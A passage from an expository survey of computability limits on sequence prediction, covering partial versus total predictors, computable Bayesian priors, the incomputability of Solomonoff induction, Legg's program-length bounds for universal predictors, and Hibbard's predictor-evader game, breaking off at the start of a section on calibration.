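Kalociński and Steifer use a similar class in which the opening 0s instead give a predictor's number. For each total predictor, numbered $k$, the class contains the sequence that begins with $k$ 0s and a 1 and continues with the opposite of that predictor's guesses. Every total predictor fails on its own sequence, but a partial predictor can count the opening 0s, run predictor $k$ and output the opposite of its guesses.

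The partial predictor succeeds here only because the data come from the class. On other data, the opening 0s may give the number of a program that never halts. Kalociński and Steifer prove that no computable learner for this class, even a randomized one, can also do nearly as well as the class's best member on arbitrary data.

At least some of the advantage of partial predictors does not depend on self-describing sequences. Such examples may seem like coding tricks, because a sequence that describes itself under one numbering of programs may not under another, and we have no reason to expect natural data to begin with the number of their own program. Belot replies that Podnieks's partial predictor weakly learns every computable sequence without any such label, while no total predictor even beats chance on all of them.

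This reply works for weak learning but largely fails to answer the objection to the examples of learning. If a program can list a class, a total predictor can learn it, so partial predictors can have an advantage only on classes that are not contained in any computable list. Kalociński and Steifer find that partial predictors also gain nothing against their adversary if a program can list the class.

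*Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) reaches a related conclusion about PAC learning, in which a learner must classify new cases with small error after most training sets. The known classes that are learnable in principle but not by a program all depend on a numbering of proofs, formulas or programs. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, such as that a program can list the class, every class that is "natural" in a precise technical sense is learnable by a program if it is learnable at all. The result concerns a different kind of learning and a different comparison, but it also suggests that such gaps rarely matter outside specially constructed examples.

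### What a computable Bayesian gives up

A Bayesian could try to match partial predictors by choosing a suitable prior. Here a prior assigns a positive probability to every finite string, and these probabilities determine the probability of the next bit.

In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot considers two standards for such a prior. One requires the probability of the correct next bit to converge to 1. Under this standard, computable priors can succeed on exactly the classes that total predictors can learn. Rounding the probabilities of a successful prior gives a total predictor. Conversely, Bārzdiņš's theorem provides a computable list of sequences, and a prior that gives them weights of 9/10, 9/100, 9/1000 and so on meets the standard on every sequence in the list.

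The other standard only requires the correct bit to be the more probable one from some point on. Belot calls this diffident learning, and by this standard a computable prior can match any partial predictor $p$. After a string $\sigma$, the probability that the next bit is 1 depends on what happens when we run $p$ on $\sigma$:

- If $p$ halts after $k$ steps and guesses 1, the probability is $\tfrac12+10^{-(k+1)}$.
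- If $p$ halts after $k$ steps and guesses 0, the probability is $\tfrac12-10^{-(k+1)}$.
- If $p$ never halts, the probability is exactly $\tfrac12$.

As in the earlier example, where each probability depended on whether a program halts, we can calculate the probability to any desired accuracy but cannot always compare it with one half. The prior is therefore computable on every string, although the search for the more probable bit may never finish. Applying the construction to Podnieks's predictor gives a computable prior whose more probable bit is right almost all the time on every computable sequence.

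But the probabilities stay between 0.49 and 0.51 however much data the Bayesian sees. Suppose $p$ takes at least $n$ steps on a string of $n$ bits, as it must if it reads all of them. Then a gambler who bets at even odds in proportion to these probabilities would make a total profit of less than 5 percent, even if $p$ were right forever.

A cleverer prior can't fully avoid this. Suppose that on every sequence in a class, a computable prior eventually always gives the correct next bit the higher probability, and its probabilities eventually stay at least $\varepsilon$ away from one half. Calculating these probabilities to within $\varepsilon/2$ and guessing the bit that looks more probable gives a total predictor that learns the whole class. By Bārzdiņš's theorem, the class must lie inside a computably listed family. To go beyond such families, a computable prior must keep returning to probabilities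 arbitrarily close to one half on at least some sequences.

A Bayesian who knows that the data are computable faces a further drawback. Such a Bayesian would naturally put all the prior probability on computable sequences. There are only countably many of these, so the prior is a weighted average of individual sequences, and the Bayesian learns each sequence that has positive weight. Every finite string has positive probability, so at least one sequence with positive weight begins with it.

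This lets a program win the Banach-Mazur game for Player 2 against the class of sequences the prior learns. After each of Player 1's moves, the program searches for a continuation after which it can compute which next bit is more probable, then plays that continuation followed by the less probable bit. The class is therefore effectively meagre, so it cannot include all the self-describing sequences. Belot leaves open whether such a prior could still weakly learn every computable sequence, though he expects it could not.

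The prior built from a partial predictor has the opposite problem. It never gives the next bit a probability above 0.51, so every individual infinite sequence has probability zero. There are only countably many computable sequences, so together they also have probability zero. A Bayesian with this prior is therefore certain that the data are not computable, even while making the same guesses as a program that predicts computable data.

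## Does Solomonoff induction escape the argument?

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a Bayesian method whose prior gives some weight to every hypothesis that a program can express. It succeeds on every computable sequence. It escapes the argument because the argument constructs its counterexample with a program that calculates the predictor's output, and no program can calculate the output of Solomonoff induction. Whether something that no program can calculate counts as a method of prediction remains open.

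### The universal mixture and its guarantees

A probability measure $\mu$ gives each finite string $x$ the probability that the data begin with $x$. The empty string has probability 1, and the probability of any other string is divided between its two continuations:

$$\mu(\lambda)=1,\qquad \mu(x0)+\mu(x1)=\mu(x).$$

The measure's probability that the next bit after $x$ is $b$ is $\mu(xb)/\mu(x)$. A measure is computable if a program can calculate $\mu(x)$ to any desired accuracy for any string $x$. For example, the measure for fair coin tosses is computable, since it gives every string of length $n$ probability $2^{-n}$. Each computable sequence also has a computable measure, which gives probability 1 to the sequence's initial segments and 0 to all other strings.

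There are only countably many programs, so we can number the computable measures $\mu_1,\mu_2,\ldots$ and give them positive weights $w_1,w_2,\ldots$ that add up to 1. The universal mixture is their weighted average:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x).$$

A Bayesian who starts with these weights and updates them after every bit makes the same predictions as the mixture. Since no term in the sum is negative, $\xi(x)\ge w_i\,\mu_i(x)$ for every string $x$ and every $i$, a property called dominance.

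Dominance limits how much worse the mixture can do than any computable predictor. A predictor's total log loss on $x$ is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to the whole string, because multiplying the probabilities of the successive bits gives the probability of the string. The mixture's extra loss compared with $\mu_i$, known as its regret, is therefore

$$-\log_2\xi(x)-\big(-\log_2\mu_i(x)\big)=\log_2\frac{\mu_i(x)}{\xi(x)}\le-\log_2 w_i.$$

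If $\mu_i$ has weight $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, the mixture loses at most 20 bits more than $\mu_i$ in total, however long the sequence is. Over a million predictions, that averages at most 0.00002 bits per prediction.

The bound can be explained in terms of betting. Using the mixture is equivalent to dividing one unit of money among all the predictors in proportion to their weights and betting each share according to its predictor's predictions. The share assigned to $\mu_i$ is always worth $2^{-20}$ times what the full unit would be worth if it were all bet according to $\mu_i$, and the total is at least as large as that share.

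If $\mu_i$ puts all its probability on a single computable sequence, then $\mu_i$ loses nothing on that sequence, so the mixture loses at most 20 bits in total. The mixture can therefore give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 20 times, because it loses at least one bit each time.

The mixture's probabilities also converge to the true ones when the data are drawn at random from a computable measure. Suppose $\mu_i$ generates the data, and let $d_n$ be the difference between the mixture's probability and the true probability that bit $n$ is 1. By a standard inequality, $d_n^2$ is at most the mixture's expected extra loss at that step. If $\mu_i$ has weight $2^{-20}$, the expected sum of the $d_n^2$ is at most 20, so the expected number of steps with an error of a tenth or more is at most 2,000. If the errors had a positive chance of exceeding some fixed size infinitely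 often, the expected sum would be infinite. So with probability 1 the errors tend to zero. Sterkenburg gives a similar proof and credits the result to a 1978 paper by Solomonoff.

Convergence requires the data to come from a computable measure. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, the limits on what statisticians can compute do not apply to nature. The regret bound, however, holds for every string, whether or not it comes from a computable measure. Sterkenburg compares the bound to the defence of induction in which Hans Reichenbach claimed only that induction would succeed if any method could.

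But low regret does not guarantee convergence on every sequence where some computable predictor converges. A predictor that gives the $n$th correct bit probability $1-1/(n+1)$ converges to certainty, yet its total loss is infinite, so a mixture could keep its regret small and still make occasional errors forever.

### Why no program can calculate the mixture

If a program could calculate the mixture, we could use it to construct a computable sequence on which the mixture loses more than $n-\varepsilon$ bits in the first $n$ steps. But the mixture gives positive weight to that sequence's own computable measure, which limits its total loss. If the weight is $2^{-20}$, the mixture can never lose more than 20 bits on the sequence, yet it would lose more than 20 in the first 21 steps. A smaller weight would only delay the contradiction, so no program can calculate the mixture, whichever positive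 weights we choose.

Solomonoff noted in 1964 that this mixture is not computable. In terms of Putnam's two conditions, it satisfies convergence but not effectiveness.

### Approximation from below

Solomonoff proposed other versions of his predictor, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970. These versions only require a program that approximates each probability from below, with estimates that never fall but may still rise by an unknown amount.

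Approximating probabilities from below would not help if we kept to ordinary measures. The probabilities of all strings of length $n$ add up to 1, so once their estimates add up to 0.99, none of them can rise by more than 0.01. By waiting for a sum closer to 1, a program could calculate every probability to any accuracy, so the measure would be computable.

Levin's framework allows some of the probability to go missing. A semimeasure $\nu$ satisfies

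$$\nu(\lambda)\le1,\qquad \nu(x0)+\nu(x1)\le\nu(x).$$

Missing probability arises naturally when a program reads random coin tosses and writes output bits that it cannot erase. Let $\nu(x)$ be the probability that its output begins with $x$. We can approximate $\nu(x)$ from below by running the program on more and more inputs for longer and longer, and adding up the probabilities of the inputs that have produced $x$ so far, counting overlapping inputs only once.

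If the program can stop writing, the probabilities of a string's two one-bit extensions can add up to less than the probability of the string itself. For example, suppose a program reads one coin toss. If the toss is 0, the program writes 0s forever, and if it is 1, the program writes a single 1 and then runs forever without writing anything else. Then $\nu(1)=\tfrac12$, but $\nu(10)$ and $\nu(11)$ are both 0.

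The semimeasures that a program can approximate from below are exactly those that arise from programs of this kind. We can list all these programs because we no longer have to exclude the ones that get stuck. Partial predictors have the same advantage over total ones.

We can then write a universal program that reads its first random bits as a description of some program on the list and runs that program on the remaining random bits. If the description of program $i$ is $k_i$ bits long, and each description shows where it ends, the universal program's semimeasure is

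$$U(x)=\sum_i 2^{-k_i}\,\nu_i(x)$$

for every non-empty $x$. The universal program is itself one of the programs on the list, so $U$ belongs to the class of semimeasures that it averages. It dominates every member of this class, including all the computable measures, so it has the same two guarantees. A predictor with a 20-bit description has weight $2^{-20}$, and using $U$ instead costs at most 20 extra bits.

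This weighting favors simpler hypotheses, and writers on Solomonoff induction often present it as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve preference. But the guarantees follow from dominance, which requires only that every weight be positive. Sterkenburg therefore doubts that the guarantees show why preferring simplicity leads to good predictions.

### Why the predictions are harder to approximate

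To predict the next bit, we need the ratio $U(x1)/U(x)$. A program can approximate both numbers from below, but the ratio of its estimates can go down as well as up. If the estimates are 0.03 for $U(x1)$ and 0.04 for $U(x)$, the ratio is 0.75. If the estimate for $U(x)$ later rises to 0.10 while the other stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.3.

Sterkenburg adapts Putnam's construction, using runs of 1s, to show that no other method can approximate the predictions from below. Suppose a program could produce rising estimates of the probability of a 1 after any string. A builder could then search longer and longer runs of 1s in parallel until the estimate for another 1 after one of them passes one half. The builder would write that run followed by a 0 and repeat the process from there.

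Every search ends because any finite string followed by endless 1s is a computable sequence. On such a sequence, $U$'s probability for another 1 converges to 1, so after a long enough run of 1s, the estimates of that probability eventually pass one half. Since the estimates never fall, the true probability is also above one half when the builder writes the 0.

The builder therefore writes a computable sequence in which $U$ gives every 0 a probability below one half. Each 0 then adds more than one bit to $U$'s log loss. If the sequence's measure has weight $2^{-20}$, the total loss is at most 20 bits, so the sequence must contain fewer than 20 zeros, but the builder writes infinitely many. This contradiction shows that no program can approximate $U$'s predictions from below. Sterkenburg credits Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter with the first proof, in 2015.

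The predictions are still limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, with no known bound on the remaining error. The program divides its current estimate of $U(x1)$ by its current estimate of $U(x)$. A builder that relied on these estimates could get 0.75 and write a 0 when the true probability of a 1 was only 0.3. $U$ might then have assigned the 0 a higher probability than the 1, so there is no contradiction.

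### What a halting oracle changes

Even if we accept limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods, no limit-computable predictor does nearly as well as every other one. A halting oracle, an idealised device that correctly determines whether any given program will halt, helps to show why.

A program with a halting oracle can calculate any limit-computable number to any desired accuracy. For each estimate in turn, it uses the oracle to check whether any later estimate differs from it by more than, say, 0.001. The oracle can answer this because it amounts to whether a search will halt. When the answer is no, the current estimate is within 0.001 of the number.

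An algorithm with a halting oracle can therefore run any limit-computable predictor and write the less probable bit at each step, to within a small error in the probabilities. This produces a limit-computable sequence on which the predictor's loss grows without bound, although another limit-computable predictor gets every bit right. The same construction works against $U$. $U$ still succeeds on ordinary computable sequences, but no program can produce the sequence built against it without the oracle.

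Adding every measure that a program with the halting oracle can calculate gives a new mixture that succeeds on the builder's sequence. But no program with that oracle can calculate the new mixture, because the oracle only decides whether ordinary programs halt. Deciding whether programs that use the oracle halt requires a stronger oracle, and a builder with that stronger oracle can construct a sequence on which the new mixture fails.

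Using semimeasures at the higher level doesn't help either. A program with the oracle can again approximate a universal semimeasure from below, but the argument with runs of 1s shows that the program cannot approximate the semimeasure's predictions from below. Sterkenburg concludes that the strategy fails at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, the series of levels obtained by repeatedly adding stronger halting oracles.

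### How much extra computing power is enough?

A predictor that only has to succeed on ordinary computable sequences needs less computational power, and a halting oracle is enough. The predictor can then use learning by enumeration. It goes through a list of all programs and predicts the next bit using the first one that reproduces the data so far and outputs another bit. It uses the oracle to check whether a program does this before running it, so it never waits for a program that runs forever without producing the next bit.

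Even this is more than necessary. Adleman and Blum showed in *Inductive inference and unsolvability* (1991) that a closely related problem is strictly easier than the halting problem. In their problem, a learner sees the values of a computable function one at a time and must eventually settle on a program that computes it. This differs from predicting the next bit, because a learner can predict every bit correctly without ever settling on a correct program.

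*Extremes in the Degrees of Inferability*, by Fortnow, Gasarch and colleagues, gives the exact condition for this goal. An oracle is enough if and only if it is "high", which is equivalent to a program with the oracle being able to compute a function $g$ that eventually exceeds every computable function. The learner can use $g$ to set deadlines, because any program that computes a whole function produces its $n$th value within $g(n)$ steps, with finitely many exceptions. It can discard a program that misses the deadline $g(n)+c$ and try it again later with a larger $c$, so it never has to wait forever. Some high oracles cannot solve the halting problem.

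The number of questions also matters. A learner with a halting oracle cannot succeed on every computable function if it asks only finitely many questions. If the number of questions has a limit fixed in advance, no oracle lets it do so.

Much weaker oracles can suffice if the learner may keep switching between different correct programs. Cholak and colleagues had reported evidence in *Degrees of Inferability* that this kind of learning also required a high oracle, but Fortnow and colleagues proved that some low oracles are enough. An oracle is low if an ordinary halting oracle can decide whether any given program that uses the low oracle will halt. A low oracle cannot solve the halting problem.

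A simpler argument shows that a low oracle can be enough for predicting bits. It uses a table with a row for each program and a column for each place in the sequence. If a program outputs an $n$th bit, that bit goes in column $n$ of its row, and arbitrary bits fill the remaining spaces. Every computable sequence appears as a row, so no program can calculate the table. But by the low basis theorem, a standard result that Fortnow and colleagues also use, some way of filling the spaces lets a program with a low oracle calculate the whole table.

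A predictor can use this table to learn by enumeration, so it always makes a guess and eventually stops making errors. Predicting every computable sequence therefore requires some incomputable information, but much less than a halting oracle provides.

### Can an incomputable predictor serve as an ideal?

Supporters of Solomonoff induction treat it as an ideal that practical methods should approximate, and do not claim that anyone could run it exactly. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi write in their textbook on Kolmogorov complexity that a Bayesian learner with a universal prior "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction. A 2024 paper that Hutter co-wrote describes the theory as a foundation for an ideal prediction system. Solomonoff called it a "gold standard" in 1997. Practical methods usually approximate it by limiting how long each program may run, and the approximations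 approach the original definition as that limit grows.

Sterkenburg objects that every computable approximation loses the property that made the ideal universal. A user who needs a prediction has to stop improving the estimates at some point. If a program determines when to stop, the procedure is a computable predictor and therefore fails on some computable sequence. If no program could determine this, no machine could carry out the procedure.

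Supporters can reply that the approximations have useful guarantees. A program can calculate a mixture over all the sequences whose $n$th bit takes at most $2^n$ steps to compute. This mixture dominates each of their measures, so the regret bound applies to all of them, and a longer time limit extends the bound to more sequences. But we can prove these guarantees without the incomputable ideal. Sterkenburg argues that the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible in the prior.

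The advice also doesn't determine which hypotheses to include first. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction if we choose a suitable universal program and time limit. We can design the universal program so that the given predictor is the only one it has time to run. There may be good reasons to prefer a more natural universal program, but they would have to come from outside the theory, because every universal program gives the same guarantees in the limit.

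Sterkenburg also questions why anyone who accepts an incomputable ideal should prefer semimeasures to the original mixture over computable measures. The original mixture is simpler to define, and its probabilities for the next bit always add up to 1. Some authors interpret the missing probability in a semimeasure as the chance that the sequence ends. He replies that if the framework is as general as its supporters say, we could encode that possibility in the bits themselves.

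The choice of universal program leads to a further objection, which Sterkenburg credits to a 2023 paper by Sven Neth. Supporters usually answer the charge that this choice is arbitrary by pointing out that the predictions of any two universal mixtures almost certainly converge if the data come from a computable measure. Computable approximations have no such guarantee. One might give positive weight to a certain computable sequence and come to predict each bit with probability near one, while another keeps giving every bit of that sequence probability one half. Neth concludes that supporters cannot rely on both approximations to deal with incomputability and convergence to deal with arbitrariness.

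## How long must a powerful predictor's program be?

Every computable approximation of Solomonoff induction fails on some computable sequence, as Sterkenburg stresses. In 2006, Legg showed how simple that sequence can be. His main result is that a total predictor needs a program of about $n$ bits to learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$. Complexity here is Kolmogorov complexity, which for a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses.

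### The lower bound

The builder that writes a predictor's diagonal sequence consists of the predictor's program and a few instructions for running it and flipping its guesses. These instructions are the same for every predictor. If they take $c$ bits, a total predictor $p$ and its diagonal sequence $x$ satisfy

$$K(x)\le K(p)+c.$$

Now suppose that $p$ learns every sequence of complexity at most $n$. It is wrong about every bit of $x$, so the complexity of $x$ must be greater than $n$. Therefore

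$$K(p)>n-c.$$

The constant depends on the programming language but not on $p$ or $n$. If the builder's instructions took 200 bits, a predictor that learned every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 would need more than 800 bits. One that learned every sequence of complexity up to a million would need more than 999,800 bits.

The same bound applies to a total predictor that only has to beat chance on each sequence, because $p$ is wrong about every bit of its diagonal sequence. More computing time does not lower the bound. Suppose we approximate Solomonoff induction by running each program for up to $2^k$ steps after $k$ bits of data, and then raise the limit to $2^{2^k}$. This change adds only a few bits to the predictor's program, so the new predictor still fails on a sequence with a short program.

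### A predictor of almost the minimum length

Legg also constructs a total predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ and is only slightly longer than the bound requires. Let $h$ be the number of programs of at most $n$ bits that output bits forever. The predictor stores $h$, and after $k$ bits of data it does the following:

1. It runs all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have produced $k+1$ bits.
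2. Among those $h$ programs, it takes the first in alphabetical order whose output matches the data, and guesses that program's next bit.
3. If none of them matches, it guesses 0.

The first step always ends, because $h$ programs never stop producing bits. At first, the predictor may select some programs that later get stuck. But there are only finitely many programs of at most $n$ bits, so the outputs of those that get stuck have a maximum length. Once the data are longer than that, the predictor selects exactly the $h$ programs that run forever. From then on, it learns by enumeration from a finite list that includes the true sequence.

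There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of at most $n$ bits, so $h$ has at most $n+1$ binary digits. For $n=1000$, that is at most 1,001 digits, plus about 20 bits to mark where the number ends, or about 1,021 bits in total. The rest of the program has a fixed length.

The predictor has to store $h$ because no program can compute it from $n$. If one could, the predictor would only need to store $n$. Writing the number one million takes about 30 bits, including a marker for where it ends, so a predictor of about 30 bits plus a constant could learn every sequence of complexity up to a million. For large enough $n$, a predictor this short would contradict the lower bound.

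The predictor can fail if its stored value of $h$ is wrong. If the value is too high, the predictor will at some point wait forever for a program that has got stuck, so it is not total. If the value is too low, the predictor may always stop waiting before the slowest program has produced its next bit, and never learn that program's sequence.

A partial predictor can do without $h$ by using Podnieks's search, limited to programs of at most $n$ bits, and guessing the next bit output by the first program that reproduces the data. If the true sequence has complexity at most $n$, the search always ends. Each wrong guess eliminates a program, so the predictor makes fewer than $2^{n+1}$ errors and learns the sequence. For $n=1000$, its program contains a number that takes less than 20 bits to write, while the total predictor's program contains a number that takes about 1,021 bits.

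Legg's lower bound therefore applies only to total predictors. The partial predictor runs forever on data that no program of at most $n$ bits generates, and a predictor needs the extra thousand bits only to guarantee a guess on that data too.

### Simple predictors and complex sequences

A predictor can be far simpler than some of the sequences it learns. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that is all 0s after some point, however complex its beginning. A simple predictor can succeed even when the complex part never ends, as Legg (2008) shows with an example in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*.

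If a block of a million random bits repeats forever, describing the rest of the sequence from any point takes about a million bits, because the description has to include the block. Yet one short predictor learns every sequence that eventually repeats, because it can copy the repeating block from the data and its program does not have to contain it.

Legg therefore introduces a second measure of a sequence's complexity, the length of the shortest total predictor that learns it. This length is small for the repeating block. It is never much more than the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, because a predictor can always contain the shortest program that generates the sequence.

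For some sequences both measures are high. Legg proves that for every $n$ there is a computable sequence, with Kolmogorov complexity only slightly above $n$, that no total predictor shorter than $n$ bits learns. The lower bound doesn't imply this, because each short predictor might fail on a different sequence, while Legg's result requires a single sequence on which they all fail.

Legg constructs it by combining the short predictors into one. Let $m$ be the number of total predictors with programs shorter than $n$ bits. The combined predictor stores $m$. After $k$ bits of data, it runs every program shorter than $n$ bits on every string of up to $k$ bits, until $m$ of them have returned a prediction for every string. It then outputs the prediction of whichever of these $m$ programs has made the fewest errors so far. Once $k$ is large enough, these $m$ programs are exactly the total predictors.

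The combined predictor is total, so it has a diagonal sequence, on which every guess it copies is wrong. Suppose one of the short predictors made only five errors on this sequence. The combined predictor would then always copy a predictor with at most five errors so far, and each step would add one error to the predictor it copied. After at most $6m$ steps, all $m$ predictors would have more than five errors, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any finite number of errors, so every short predictor makes infinitely many errors on this sequence.

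The sequence's program contains $m$, which has at most $n$ binary digits, so the sequence's complexity is about $n$ plus a small multiple of $\log_2 n$. No computable sequence defeats all total predictors, but this one only has to defeat finitely many, and a program can contain how many there are.

### Hard sequences are slow to compute

Sequences that only long predictors can learn are extremely slow to generate. Legg gives a short program for a total predictor that learns every sequence whose $k$th bit takes fewer than $2^k$ steps to compute for all but finitely many $k$. After seeing $k$ bits, the predictor runs every program of up to $k$ bits for $2^{k+1}$ steps each. It finds the first program that outputs those $k$ bits followed by another bit, and predicts that bit. If there is no such program, it predicts 1.

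If a sequence requires a longer predictor than this one, every program for it must exceed the limit of $2^k$ steps infinitely often. The same is true for $2^{2^k}$ or any other computable limit, except that the predictor needs a few extra bits to specify the limit. Legg concludes that such sequences are "practically impossible to compute".

In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard uses this result to argue that the situation is less bleak than Legg suggests. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can have performed at most $10^{120}$ elementary operations in its history. For $k$ above 400, $2^k$ exceeds that number, so nothing in the universe could generate the hard sequences. Hibbard proposes accepting Legg's short predictor as an elegant universal predictor for everything the universe can generate.

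Hibbard admits that nobody could run this predictor. After $k$ bits it runs about $2^{k+1}$ programs for up to $2^{k+1}$ steps each, which could exceed Lloyd's limit within the first two hundred bits. Applying a physical limit to a guarantee about infinite sequences is also a problem, because a universe that can perform only finitely many operations generates only finite sequences, and every predictor makes finitely many errors on those.

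Hibbard's reply shows that sequences requiring long predictors have little practical importance. But a predictor fast enough for people to run still fails on its diagonal sequence, which is also fast to generate. Legg notes that, for the same reason, his lower bound also holds for complexity measures that count time or memory, as long as flipping a bit takes little of either.

### Hibbard's prediction game

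Hibbard turns this competition into a game between a predictor and an evader, both programs that always halt. In each round the evader outputs a bit and the predictor tries to match it. Each sees the other's past outputs. The evader has to infer the predictor's program from its past guesses, whereas a program that generates a diagonal sequence contains the predictor's program.

Choose any computable time limit that increases from round to round. Hibbard proves two things:

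- One predictor eventually wins every round against any evader that keeps to the limit.
- One evader eventually wins every round against any predictor that keeps to the limit.

Both use the method of Legg's short predictor. After $k$ rounds, the winning predictor runs every evader program of up to $k$ bits, within the time limit, on the guesses it has made so far. It finds the first program that reproduces the evader's bits and guesses that program's next bit. The winning evader does the same with predictor programs and outputs the opposite of the matching program's next guess.

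The two results are compatible because each winner has to simulate a huge number of possible opponents, which takes much longer than those opponents are allowed to run. Hibbard calls the game an arms race in computing resources. A player that makes truly random choices wins half the rounds on average against any opponent. But if a program generates the choices, a player with enough extra computing power can learn to predict them.

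The proof requires an enormous difference in computing power, so Hibbard also ran experiments with simple players that used lookup tables to learn each other's behaviour. The players usually began with tables of equal size, and a player's table grew when it won a round and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually took all the capacity and kept it, though more frequent random choices made the game stable. Giving winners more capacity makes it much more likely that one player will take everything, so the experiments are weak evidence about competitions where winning does not increase a player's computing power.

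Hibbard proposed a measure of intelligence based on this kind of game in 2011. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) separates the proposal into two ideas. The first is to rate a predictor by how fast the running times of the opponents it defeats can grow, whereas Legg's results rate it by the complexity of the sequences it learns. The second is a particular way of measuring the growth in running times, which the paper describes as somewhat arbitrary and compares with alternatives.

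### What a formal system cannot prove

Legg's last theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for which a program can check whether any given proof is correct. Suppose such a system can express statements of the form "$p$ is a total predictor that learns every sequence of complexity at most $n$". Legg proves that above some threshold for $n$, the system cannot prove any true statement of this form, although infinitely many such statements are true.

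Suppose we write a search program that contains $n$ and goes through all the proofs in the system. When it finds a proof that some predictor $p$ learns every sequence of complexity at most $n$, it outputs $p$ and halts. Apart from $n$, everything in the search program has a fixed length, and $n$ takes only a little more than $\log_2 n$ bits. If the search succeeded, the search program would be a short description of $p$. But $p$ must have complexity greater than $n-c$. For large $n$ this is a contradiction, so no such proof exists.

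Legg states the theorem for any consistent system. However, the argument relies on $p$ really learning all those sequences, so it needs the stronger assumption that the system's theorems of this form are true.

The proof follows Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Chaitin showed that every sound formal system has a threshold such that the system cannot prove, for any particular string, that the string's complexity exceeds it. Only finitely many strings have complexity at or below the threshold, so nearly all of these unprovable statements are true. His argument also uses a search through proofs. If the search found a proof that some string was very complex, the search program would be a short description of that string.

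Complex strings are easy to produce, even though we cannot prove that they are complex. A string of ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly has complexity above nine thousand. Producing one of Legg's powerful predictors is much harder. For $n=1000$, the chance of getting all 1,001 binary digits of $h$ right by tossing coins is one in $2^{1001}$.

Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language, the threshold is on the order of 1,000. He gives no calculation, and *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) repeats the figure without one. The proof works once $n$ exceeds, roughly, the length of the program that searches for proofs plus the length of the builder's fixed instructions. For his estimate to hold, the two together must fit into about a thousand bits, or 125 characters of text. A less compact language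 would give a higher figure.

### Must general prediction become experimental?

Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour", because such predictors have long programs that are hard to analyse, and because above the threshold it is impossible to prove that they work.

Legg's own construction is a counterexample to the first reason. For $n=1000$, the predictor that stores $h$ has a program of more than a thousand bits, but three steps describe it and a short argument proves that it works. Almost all of the program is a single number with about 300 decimal digits. A program's length measures how much information it contains, which can differ greatly from how difficult its ideas are. Legg could correctly reply that a predictor nobody can write down is not a usable theory, but the difficulty then comes from missing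 information, not from complicated mathematics.

The second reason is stronger, but it applies to a very demanding property. We can prove that one of the roughly $2^{1001}$ possible values of $h$ gives a total predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000. If 1,000 is above the threshold, we cannot prove which value does. But we can prove that the partial predictor described earlier, which stores $n$ instead of $h$, learns all of these sequences, and that Legg's short predictor learns every sequence within the time limit. The theorem therefore gives little support to Legg's broader claim that it limits the mathematical study of "intelligent systems in general".

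Experiments would not find the missing predictors either. No finite number of tests can show that a program halts on every string or that it learns every required sequence, since the sequences are infinite. And if a computer chooses the candidates, runs the tests and picks the winner, the whole search is a program. If it picked a total predictor that learned every sequence of complexity up to $n$, the search program and any outside data it used would together describe that predictor, so they would need about $n$ bits too. Experiments can find predictors that work well on the kinds of data people have, but that doesn't require learning every sequence up to a given complexity.

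Legg's theorems also do not account for how quickly a predictor learns. The predictor that stores $h$ may not start to succeed until the data are longer than the longest output of any program of at most $n$ bits that gets stuck. This length grows faster than any computable function of $n$, so even someone who knew $h$ for $n=1000$ would find the predictor useless. The lower bound does not have this weakness, because a total predictor is wrong about its diagonal sequence from the first bit.

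Legg, Poland and Zeugmann compare these results with guarantees that account for how quickly Bayesian learners learn. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the gap between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all predictions. If the true hypothesis has prior weight $w$, a learner that averages all its hypotheses, as the universal mixture does, has a total expected error of at most $\ln(1/w)$. For a learner that always follows the most probable hypothesis, the bound is $21/w$. With a weight of $2^{-20}$, the first bound is about 14 and the second is about 22 million. Legg and colleagues note that the second bound is the best possible in some cases, though the actual error is often much smaller. Both guarantees require the true hypothesis to be among those the learner considers.

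Legg extends his theorems to agents that learn from rewards, because these agents have to predict which actions will bring a reward. For example, an environment could reward the agent whenever its action matches the next bit of a sequence. To get every reward from some point on, the agent would have to learn the sequence. A computable agent that did this for every sequence of complexity up to $n$ would need a program of about $n$ bits, provided it chose an action after every history.

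Legg considers restricting the sequences to make general prediction more tractable. Limiting the time a program may take to generate each bit makes the problem trivial if the predictor has unlimited time, because his short predictor solves it. Limiting the generating program's memory also makes the problem trivial, because the program's output must then eventually repeat. He suggests that the only reasonable option may be to restrict both the generating programs and the predictors, and perhaps to measure how fast the predictors learn. In his thesis, he adds that this requires a measure of complexity that counts time and memory as well as program length, and that the theory of such measures is "notoriously difficult to work with".

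## Can a deterministic forecaster be calibrated on every sequence?

No deterministic forecaster, meaning one whose forecast depends only on the past outcomes, is calibrated on every sequence. This is true even of forecasters that no program can run. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts. For example, it should rain on about 30 percent of the days when it announces a 30 percent chance of rain, but it doesn't have to tell the wet days from the dry ones in advance. Calibration looks easier to achieve than learning to guess the next bit of a sequence, because a forecaster that sees no pattern can hedge by announcing a probability near 50 percent.

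### Calibration and selection rules

Let $x_k$ be 1 if it rains on day $k$ and 0 if it stays dry, and let $p_k$ be the probability of rain that the forecaster announces the day before. The discrepancy is $x_k-p_k$. A forecast of 30 percent has a discrepancy of 0.7 if it rains and −0.3 if it doesn't. If it rains on 30 percent of the days with this forecast, their discrepancies average to zero.

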